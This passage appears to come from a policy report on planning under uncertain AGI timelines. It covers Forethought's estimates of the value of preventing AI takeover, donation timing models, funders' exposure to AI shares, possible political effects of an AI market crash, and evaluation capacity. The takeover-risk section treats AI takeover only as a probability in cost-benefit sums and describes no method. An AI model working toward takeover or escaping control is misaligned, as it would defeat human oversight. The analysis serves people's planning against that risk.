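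The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about 2035 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. By then the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, a bubble may have burst and eliminated some of today's leading AI companies, and double-digit unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. He recommends relying less on approaches tailored to current conditions and avoiding statements that would discredit the people who made them if AGI took a long time.

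Delaney's argument about switching favours starting with short timelines. People who prepare for an early arrival will have time to make new plans if AGI comes late, but people who prepare for a late arrival may have no time to change course if it comes early. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement by recruiting recruiters or reaching some international agreements, where ten lost years can't be made up at the end. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

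Slow projects may also lose less to early arrival than people assume. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and it beats a quick project if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good. If quick work also has more leverage when AI arrives early, and does three times as much good in that case, the threshold rises to 1.75. Ord accepts that such a multiplier exists. He guesses that if a project that takes five to ten years to have an effect was someone's best option before, it still is about half the time.

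Delaney's other considerations depend more on who is doing the planning. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, which favors planning for later dates. Those who think the Trump administration unusually unlikely to regulate AI may also prefer to plan for its successors. Delaney finds it hard to weigh all the considerations but thinks the case for planning for short timelines is slightly stronger. He suggests using roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is 2029 in the example used earlier, compared with a median of 2033.

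### Forethought's calculation

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill tried to quantify leverage. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Their main contribution is to ask what a prevented takeover would be worth. Preventing one does more good if the future that follows is likely to go well, so

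benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

On their scale, the best achievable future counts as 1 and a takeover as 0. They estimate the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

1. Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources in only some futures, and the first factor is the chance of avoiding this over roughly the next century.
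2. The second is the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and engineered pandemics.
3. The third is the chance that enough people with good enough values hold power. "Good enough" means that careful reflection would lead them to the right values.
4. The fourth is the chance that this reflection succeeds and that people with different values can strike bargains. It could fail if, for example, a society fixed its values too early.

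| Factor | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Successful reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
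| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, so the published 0.14 seems to be a mistake. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% on her numbers but doesn't change the order.

MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's, mostly because he gives some weight to the view that very few people's values are good enough. This disagreement hardly affects the choice of date, which depends only on the ratios between scenarios. Both rate 2035 highest, with Taylor putting it about 30% above 2027 and MacAskill about 55% above.

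Suppose someone could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. On Taylor's numbers, the benefits are 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.315 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27, so this person should favour 2027. On MacAskill's numbers, the benefits are nearly equal, at 0.066 and 0.068.

That comparison covers only leverage, not probability. Suppose the early scenario has a 25% chance and the middle one 40%. The first figure is about what *Timelines to what* takes from Greenblatt for full automation by September 2028, and the second is invented. On Taylor's numbers, the early project then scores 0.079 and the later one 0.108. To justify working on the early scenario, the person would need to reduce the risk there by about 2.1 points on Taylor's numbers, or 2.5 on MacAskill's.

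These sums leave out any benefit that work on one scenario has in the other, and there is usually some. If the early project also reduced the risk by half a point in the 2035 scenario, its score would rise to 0.133 and it would win again, both here and on MacAskill's numbers. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can turn to other problems later. How much of the work carries over can therefore matter more than the differences in the table.

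The 2027 scenario looks more probable than it did in January, after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic, but only about a year remains to influence it. A researcher already inside an AI company may still achieve a 1.5-point reduction, but someone who would first need to find a job probably can't.

### The assumption about China

Taylor and MacAskill initially thought the future would probably go better if AI took longer, because a very early arrival seemed chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they realized they had underestimated how much China's influence might grow.

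Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all other countries in the 2027 scenario, 30% in the 2035 scenario and 50% in the 2045 scenario. She thinks Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. For American dominance, she puts that risk at 22%, 10% and 7% in the same three scenarios. It falls because slower change leaves more time to guard against a coup.

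To test how much this matters, we can hold China's chance at 10% throughout and give the difference to the United States. Taylor's value then rises to about 0.30 for 2035 and about 0.19 for 2045, which is still slightly below the value for 2027. But China also affects the third factor, since both authors expect Chinese dominance to leave fewer people with good values in power. If that factor also stayed at its 2035 level, the value for 2045 would be 0.22, about the same as for 2027. So how 2045 compares with 2027 depends largely on the assumption about China, but 2035 has the highest value either way.

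The assumption is hard to check because it projects today's American and Chinese political systems two decades ahead, and either could change a great deal. The forecast of growing Chinese influence has somewhat better support. Ord argues that American export controls may have given China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that by 2035 it would have had 13 years to become good at it.

Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and both authors say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They consider the method more important than the results. That seems right, since a 30% difference between products of four guesses is well within the margin of error. The numbers do show that higher takeover risk alone doesn't mean early scenarios deserve the most effort.

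The choice also depends on the goal. Some work aims to improve a future without an AI takeover, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups. This work is useful only if no takeover happens, which Forethought considers more likely if AI arrives later, so it tentatively recommends planning for an arrival around 2045. Forethought is unsure whether such work would be easier then, because people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

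### Specialising and spreading effort

Two people with the same forecast can reasonably plan for different dates. Delaney thinks employees of leading AI companies and people in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and secondary school students on longer ones. The examples below come from Delaney, Ord, and Taylor and MacAskill.

| Kind of work | Arrival for which it is most useful |
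|---|---|
| Internal policy at AI companies | Very early |
| Detailed plans based on existing techniques | Early |
| US government policy | Any date |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Middle or late |
| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | Middle or late |
| Outreach to school and college students | Middle or late |
| New research fields and organisations | Late enough for them to grow |

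One person can't do much of this at once, and splitting a week between a company's safety team and a doctorate would probably harm both. A funder or government can support all of it, and usually should, because returns diminish. The first million dollars spent on an early scenario pays for the best people available, but by the hundredth million only weaker projects are left.

If each doubling of spending on a scenario does the same amount of good, each scenario's share of the budget should be proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage. Based on the figures in *Timelines to what*, about 44% of the budget would go to work that matters before 2029, 24% to 2029–32, 19% to 2033–36 and 13% to later years. On the same figures, an individual who had to pick one specialism would choose the period before 2029.

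The best date to plan for also depends on whether someone is contributing money or labour. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because training people and starting organisations takes too long. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on short timelines, and funders to plan for a date closer to 2035. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research, provided those systems were reliably controlled.

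Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be doing too much. He admits he doesn't know how they divide their effort. *Timelines to what* suggests that the AI safety field may already be close to its recommended split. Funders can't use either judgement to decide where the next grant should go without a count of who is working on what.

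### When a plan for the wrong date does harm

Planning for the wrong date has so far wasted effort at worst, but some plans for short timelines could leave the world worse off if AGI came late.

People in AI governance have argued since late 2022 about which arrival date to plan for. One side held that if AGI arrived before 2030, it would probably come from one of fewer than 15 companies, and governments would be too slow to do much good. It recommended persuading those companies directly and tolerating more risk. For example, a funder could wait for excellent founders before backing an important new organisation if it had ten years, but should accept good ones if it had only five.

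Their opponents replied that companies rarely adopt costly safeguards unless a state requires them. They also pointed to cyber weapons, which private firms largely developed but powerful states funded and directed. Governments have since done more than the sceptics' advice might suggest. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, well before 2030. But the sceptics had defined strong action as something like forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training, and the Act doesn't go that far.

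The more general objection was that risky plans look good mainly to people who treat a forecast as a fixed date. Suppose a rushed project does 10 units of good if AGI arrives early and 5 units of harm if it arrives late, while a careful one does 4 units of good either way. The rushed project is better on average only if the chance of early arrival is above 60%. If it did no harm when AGI arrived late, that threshold would fall to 40%.

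A weak organisation could do harm by taking the place of a better one, and a public campaign about AI's dangers could do harm by convincing governments that they need to build it first. Critics argue that AI companies also do harm when they reason that AGI is coming soon and responsible people should therefore be at the front, because competing there brings it closer.

Defenders of short-timeline work answer that most of it is harmless if AGI comes late. This is plausible for research on monitoring AI systems or finding their flaws. The objection applies mainly to plans that are hard to undo, such as founding a company that builds leading models.

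Individuals can also lose by hurrying. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon projects that might peak around 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. This is one writer's impression, but the mechanism is credible, because people who keep switching have to start again each time.

### When to spend the money

Donors have to decide how fast to spend as well as what to spend on. A donor who knew that AGI would arrive in five years could give away 20% of the original fund each year, and one who knew it would take ten could give 10%. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* suggests that a donor who thinks the two equally likely should spend half the fund on each schedule. That means giving 15% a year for five years and then, if AGI hasn't arrived, 5% a year for five more.

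Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, developed a more detailed model. A single funder divides its money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

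Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well given the preparation done by then, which follows an S-shaped curve. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless.

Waiting lets the money grow, but the funder may wait too long. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research budget makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast, so spending everything at once is wasteful too. Influence also loses half its value in under three years as new developers overtake the old ones.

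Their main result is that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimate that funders actually spend at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if 2040 and 10% if 2050.

A harder problem called for faster spending with a median of 2030, but for more saving with the later medians. The S-shaped curve helps explain this, because a funder facing a hard problem gains little until it has made a great deal of progress. If AGI is probably close, the funder has to try for that progress at once, but with more time it can let its money grow first. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expected AGI soon should only occasionally save for a late arrival.

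The model needs around 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The authors think its biggest weakness is that it poorly represents research funded by other people. It also assumes that wealth grows smoothly. In October 2022 the authors estimated the effective altruism movement's funds at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Donors whose wealth is tied to AI shares could face a similar loss.

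The result also depends on what a donor wants. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* describes a model in which money left over after AGI is still valuable. In Cook and Corlouer's model, such money is worth nothing, which favours spending sooner.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used an extended version of the model to estimate how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong date. A funder who was almost certain of a medium timeline, and then learned that a short one was right, gained 40% in the model's measure of success by changing its spending. Correcting the opposite mistake gained 20%, so expecting AI too late was the worse error. These gains also support the advice of Sarma and colleagues that research funders should pay to reduce the uncertainties that matter most.

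MacAskill has more recently argued for saving much of the money until AI begins to improve itself rapidly, while spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on present opportunities. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* replies that donors can't easily go from small grants to huge ones, because they need time to see which grants worked. Cook and Corlouer's model partly supports both sides. The measure of success rose by 36% when the funder could recognise the final six months and spend 10% of its money in them, so a reserve is valuable. But expecting such a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

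## What a downturn would do to safety work and regulation

A reserve is useful only if it keeps its value until the funder needs it. Many funders of AI safety work hold shares that would fall in an AI crash, so their money could shrink just as the crash slowed AI development and gave stewards more time. Halving the growth of compute for two years would delay later milestones by about one year, according to the rough calculation given earlier. Whether anyone could use that year depends on how else the crash affected funders, legislators and AI companies.

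### Donors who own AI shares

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, using a slightly broader count of Coefficient's grants. These are four of them:

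| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A 26% stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |

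The 13 funders together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though Manifund counts some of this money twice because one funder gives it through another. More than half would come from Coefficient. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, so the field depends on fewer fortunes than it has funders.

Several of those fortunes rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But the nonprofit will still have less to give away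 if Anthropic's shares fall.

A much larger sum may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026. The company's new charitable fund, the shares its employees had pledged and the company's matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion at the offer price of $95 a share. Two trading days later, the price was $87.64 and the total was about $144 billion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

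Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and many employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. Even 1% of $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient's approximate budget for 2026. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If the shares crashed before then, much of the money would disappear.

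The field went through something similar in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half, largely because of Meta's share price (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). That November FTX collapsed, along with the fund through which Sam Bankman-Fried had been paying for work on AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks, then lifted the pause in January 2023 and set a higher bar for such grants (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). The loss of assets slowed the growth of its total grantmaking but didn't reverse it. Its grants across all causes rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, although it had planned to double them (Coefficient Giving, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*).

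A moderate fall in share prices might do even less damage now, because grantmakers are scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but depend on the very few people who can find and vet projects. Coefficient wrote it to recruit staff, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the OpenAI Foundation's expected grants for 2026 come to only 0.2% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. If that stake lost 40% of its value, the foundation would lose money that it had no immediate plans to spend.

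Organisations that have expanded because they expect more donations are most at risk. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to grow, partly to prepare them for new donors. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what Epoch had received in the previous four years. If the new donors then have much less to give, these organisations may have to lay off staff around 2029. A crash would also lower some of their costs, since they compete with AI companies for researchers and compute. If a donor's wealth fell by 40% and the cost of research by 30%, the donor could fund about 14% less research.

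### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means investing so that you have more money in the situations where it can do more good. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* gives the example of a climate charity that buys oil shares. If the world burns more oil, the charity has a bigger problem but also more money. The essay cites a 2019 proof by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran that, under fairly weak assumptions, philanthropists should invest more in such companies than they would for profit alone.

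Whether this works for AI depends on how closely share prices follow AI progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. A donor with a mixed portfolio will have $110 million either way. A donor who buys only AI shares will have either $180 million or $40 million, with equal probability, so the average return is the same. If the shares rise whenever progress is fast and fall whenever it is slow, the donor who owns them scores

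0.5 × 3 × 180 + 0.5 × 1 × 40 = 290

compared with 220 for the mixed portfolio. If share prices have nothing to do with progress, both donors score 220. If the shares fall when progress is fast and rise when it is slow, the hedge scores only 150, because the donor has the least money when it is most useful.

This example assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. Berger writes that his organisation usually assumes instead that each doubling of money does the same amount of good. On that assumption, putting everything into AI shares would do better than the mixed portfolio only if the shares moved in the right direction about 85% of the time. A small holding could still be worthwhile with a much weaker connection, which fits Roth Tran's result. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tested a range of assumptions and found that the hedge usually did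 worse than a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The hedge did better when the shares were especially volatile and followed AI progress especially closely.

In autumn 2026, AI share prices often failed to follow AI progress. A donor who had relied on Nvidia shares to pay for an urgent response to the Riemann proof would have had about half as much to spend as seven weeks earlier. But a few weeks is a short time in which to judge a strategy meant to last for years. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Its shares finished their first day well above the offer price, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). How well the hedge works therefore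 depends heavily on which shares the donor holds.

Donors' AI investments can lose value for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Competition may pass most of the benefit of better AI to customers, or a company may have borrowed too much or, like Nvidia, have trouble with its management. Governments may also restrict AI, so donors may lose money because of policies they supported, which creates a conflict of interest. A critic quoted by Transformer expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives for this reason. Coefficient announced in October that by default it would donate all its shares in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity.

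Donors who still want to hedge could sell enough shares to cover the grants they have promised. A crash would then affect future plans but not anyone's salary. Anthropic's employees can't yet sell most of their shares.

### Two predictions about politics

Money is of limited use if governments lose interest. Some people who work on AI risk expect a crash to have that effect:

1. After a crash, many people will take low share prices as evidence that AI was overrated.
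2. Those who warned about powerful AI will look as if they believed the hype.
3. Legislators concentrate on what voters and journalists consider urgent.
4. So rules for advanced AI will stall, perhaps for years.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who wants to restrict AI companies, made the opposite prediction in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year:

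1. A crash will leave AI companies short of money and distract their executives, so they will be worse at resisting restrictions.
2. Journalists and the public will turn against them over wasted money and harm.
3. Artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and others with separate complaints can agree on restrictions.
4. So a movement that has prepared can win binding rules.

Ellen also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, which is why he wants to fund a movement outside the AI safety community. The two predictions differ on whether anger over jobs, deepfakes or copyright would be enough to produce rules without the fear of powerful AI. Even if it were, those rules might do little about dangerous capabilities. A law that makes AI companies pay artists for training data could slow the companies down, but it wouldn't require anyone to test whether a model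 can help make a pathogen.

A reader of Ellen's essay doubted that a crash would cause much anger. The reader expected larger companies to buy the failing ones, people to keep using AI, and only investors who had lost money to be outraged. Ellen replied that many groups were already angry and that a crash would bring their complaints to the surface.

### What governments did after three falls

Autumn 2026 is a weak test of what a downturn would do, because the falls in AI shares were modest and politics partly caused them. According to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), investors had worried about election victories by opponents of data centres, who will take control of Congress early in 2027. Anthropic, the leading AI company, was not short of money either, since it raised $81.3 billion in its listing during one of the worst weeks of the year for AI shares.

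Government interest survived the falls in share prices. In December the White House set dates to carry out its voluntary September accord with AI companies, and calls for a slowdown continued. This is evidence that such falls don't always remove the urgency. But AI capabilities were visibly advancing at the same time, so the public had little reason to conclude that AI was overrated. They had more reason after GPT-5 launched, when interest surged in the view that AI is a normal technology.

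Ellen's first premise also has a complication, because a crash that reduced companies' political spending would cut their donations to campaigns for AI safeguards as well as their spending against regulation. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for such safeguards.

The dot-com crash led to binding rules on accounting, but not on online privacy. In July 2002, weeks after the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The act created a regulator for auditors and made executives vouch for their companies' accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission had asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000, but its new chairman said in October 2001 that he wouldn't pursue one. By then the Nasdaq had lost about two thirds of its value. The crash may not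 have been the reason, though, because a new president and the attacks of 11 September had also changed the government's priorities.

In 2008, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, took another 21 months. It was a large and binding law, which supports Ellen's view. However, the industry kept its influence while it was weak. In April 2009, Senator Dick Durbin complained that the banks were still the most powerful lobby in Congress, although many of them were relying on public money.

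In both cases legislators mostly regulated what they thought had caused the crash. If they did the same after an AI crash, they would start with circular financing and hidden data centre debt. That could slow AI development by making it more expensive to finance, but legislators would need a separate reason to regulate dangerous capabilities. Two crashes are a small sample, and neither involved a technology whose developers were warning that it could kill people.

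### A plan written before the crash

Dodd-Frank also shows the value of having a proposal ready. In 2007, before the crisis, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, published a proposal for an agency to protect borrowers from unsafe loans, and the Act created one. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, wants Congress to prepare for an AI crash in the same way. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) argues that legislators in a hurry choose quick measures and shelve reforms that take longer to design. Ramzanali told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that a crash would be a significant opportunity for policy.

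Ramzanali distinguishes a bust confined to the AI sector from a crash of the whole economy. In the dot-com bust, 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs, compared with nearly nine million Americans in the 2008 crisis. He fears that an AI bust could be closer to 2008, because AI companies own stakes in one another and because pension funds and insurers supply much of the money for data centres. The difference matters for Ellen's prediction too, because a deeper crash would weaken AI companies more but also leave legislators busier with unemployment and failing banks.

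Ramzanali's proposals include:

- limits on circular investment and hidden debt, and prosecution of any fraud
- a public cloud, built from data centres whose owners can no longer use them
- public money for AI research that companies stop funding
- more generous unemployment insurance and a public jobs programme
- a law to separate companies that develop AI models from those that own data centres, modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act, which once separated ordinary banks from investment banks
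- a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets

Most of this concerns finance, jobs and market power, but the public cloud and the agency could do the most for safety. Safety researchers outside companies often lack compute, and a public cloud could give them some. Without conditions on its use, though, it would help people who want to build more capable models just as much. Delay would also be a problem, because if Congress took as long to act as it did with Dodd-Frank, the chips would be nearly two years closer to obsolete by the time the government took them over.

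Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies but says any relief should bring a public benefit, such as a government shareholding. A government could also make relief conditional on safety tests or access for inspectors. Companies that need money within days have little power to refuse, so officials would need to write the conditions beforehand.

Some legislators from both parties are already interested. Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event* describes an event where Warren, now a Democratic senator, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn both spoke. Warren discussed debt and the lessons of 2008, while Blackburn presented a draft law to protect groups such as children and creators. They agree more on whom to target than on what to do, so the kind of coalition Ellen hopes for would still have to agree on its demands.

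### AI companies under financial pressure

AI companies can cut research much faster than they can get out of a data centre lease. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* points out that training and research budgets can shrink at short notice, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Some safety work, such as preventing a model from leaking customers' data, would probably survive because customers want it. Research on how to control much more capable future systems brings in no revenue yet and would be easier to cut.

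The technology layoffs of 2022–23 offer some evidence that companies cut safety work under financial pressure. During a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, but kept a separate office that wrote those principles. Companies also close safety teams in good times. In 2024, during the AI boom, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Finance is therefore only one of the pressures on safety staff, and its importance is unclear because no AI developer has yet been through a deep downturn.

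Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, predicts in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) that American AI companies would lay off skilled employees, raise prices and seek more defence contracts if the bubble burst. It notes that the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. $200 million is 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2026, so defence work would have to grow enormously to replace lost customers.

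A downturn could change how companies behave. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was feuding with the Pentagon while its annualised revenue approached $20 billion. A company with so much other income can risk a dispute with a military customer, whereas one close to bankruptcy might accept whatever terms it was offered. Companies' voluntary safety rules are therefore likely to be weakest when money is short.

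Chatham House expects China to gain in the long run. Its AI sector draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and its developers have favoured cheaper models that anyone can download. If American firms raised their prices and limited themselves to rich customers and government work, developing countries would have more reason to choose Chinese systems. Once a country has built its public services around one supplier, switching is expensive.

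Part of this forecast rested on the claim that language models had reached a plateau, which progress in 2026 has made outdated. The argument about prices doesn't depend on a plateau, but it is about who would sell the most AI systems, not who would have the most capable ones. A purely financial crash in the United States would help Chinese developers catch up in capability only if they kept spending while the Americans cut back. Chatham House says Chinese developers aren't fully protected from such a shock either, and Google and Microsoft could continue to outspend most competitors.

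Fear of China might affect American policy even if China gained little. Companies would argue that new rules would destroy a struggling industry and give China the lead, and policymakers in Washington would be sympathetic. A weakened industry might therefore keep its political influence. Chatham House thinks the United States might tighten its controls on chip exports after a crash. Chipmakers that had lost their American customers would lobby for looser controls, since China would be one of the few large markets left.

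### Two years without new frontier models

Suppose that no company trains or releases a more capable model for two years, either because the leading developers have gone bankrupt and nobody will finance new training runs, or because companies and governments have agreed to stop. Comparing these two cases helps to separate the value of the extra time from the way stewards get it, even though the bankruptcy case is less realistic, because Google or Microsoft would probably buy a failing developer and carry on.

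After the bankruptcies, creditors would sell or rent out the chips, and universities and small firms could afford far more compute. Creditors would also own the AI models, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. A bankruptcy court tries to recover as much money as possible, so it might sell a dangerous model to a buyer with poor security. The US government can block some sales to foreigners, but a domestic buyer could be just as careless. Under an agreement, the chips and models would stay with companies that still have income from existing products and can pay for security.

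Researchers would scatter after a bankruptcy. In the discussion below his essay, Ellen worries that some of them, no longer under pressure to release products, would use the cheap compute to try new designs that might need much less compute and data. That would resemble the last AI winter, when neural networks improved with little attention from sponsors. An agreement would instead keep the research teams together, and companies could move people from training to safety or, unless the agreement prevented it, to work on better algorithms.

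After either a bankruptcy or an agreement to halt, safety researchers outside the companies would have cheaper compute if demand for training fell. A bankruptcy, however, would wipe out much of the wealth their donors hold in AI shares. An agreement would probably lower share prices too, but the governments that negotiated it would have a strong reason to fund research during the halt, and researchers could keep studying the most capable existing models with help from the people who built them.

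Both versions are vulnerable to rivals. If American companies went bankrupt, a state-backed developer in China could still go ahead, and nobody would have to report what they were training. An agreement would bind only the countries and companies that joined, but it would at least give them a reason to watch for violations. Inspectors would still need a reliable way to detect large training runs.

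The restart might be faster after an agreed halt. Suppose compute normally grows threefold each year and companies keep building data centres during a two-year halt. When it ends, they will have nine times as much compute as when it began. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, about half of the growth in AI's time horizon comes directly from training compute. So even if algorithms had not improved, about a year's worth of progress would arrive almost at once, and the halt would delay AI by only about a year. If companies had also kept improving their algorithms, there might be almost no delay.

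After a bankruptcy, lenders would have to regain confidence before anyone built much, so the lost growth in compute would return gradually. The delay could be longer than under the agreement, but stewards would have less money and less access to use it well, and nobody could choose when it ended. Under the agreement, negotiators could set conditions for restarting and limit the size of the first new training runs. They could also restrict data centre construction during the halt to make the jump in compute afterwards smaller, but that would make the agreement more expensive for companies and harder to negotiate.

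## Planning without a known date: standing capacity, triggers and control of the pace

Conditions for restarting AI training are useful only if someone can check whether a new model meets them. Evaluators take years to train, so a government that doesn't know when it will need them has to keep some on staff permanently. It can also decide in advance which observations will trigger stronger safeguards, or try to slow AI development until the safeguards catch up. Governments and companies tried all of these in 2026, with mixed results.

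### Sorting policies by how much they depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worth having on any timeline, such as building technical expertise and forums for international talks, from those that make sense on only one. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timelines openly, so that they know which policies to reconsider when the forecasts change.

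They also match policies to the evidence that should prompt them, using the distinction between the dates of capability, deployment and transformation.

| Policy area | Evidence to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, even in an unreleased model | Some harms don't depend on wide use |
| Research funding, talent and infrastructure | None, because support should be continuous | Stopping and restarting wastes years of work |
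| Jobs, wages and retraining | Measured economic effects | Governments can adjust the response as the data come in |

No policy area in this scheme depends mainly on deployment. Consumer protection would, because a rule about how chatbots treat children matters once many children use them.

The rule for jobs depends on disruption taking years. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI automated much office work quickly, retraining might not help because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Under the rule for security, evaluators also have to judge whether defenders or attackers gain more from a model that finds software flaws, since it helps both.

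### Evaluators, technical staff and monitoring

Standing capacity means the people and tools that a steward keeps ready regardless of forecasts. It takes more work to maintain than laboratory equipment because tests of AI go out of date. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and test questions leak into training data. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new tests and hold some of them secret. If large advances come in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, so Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

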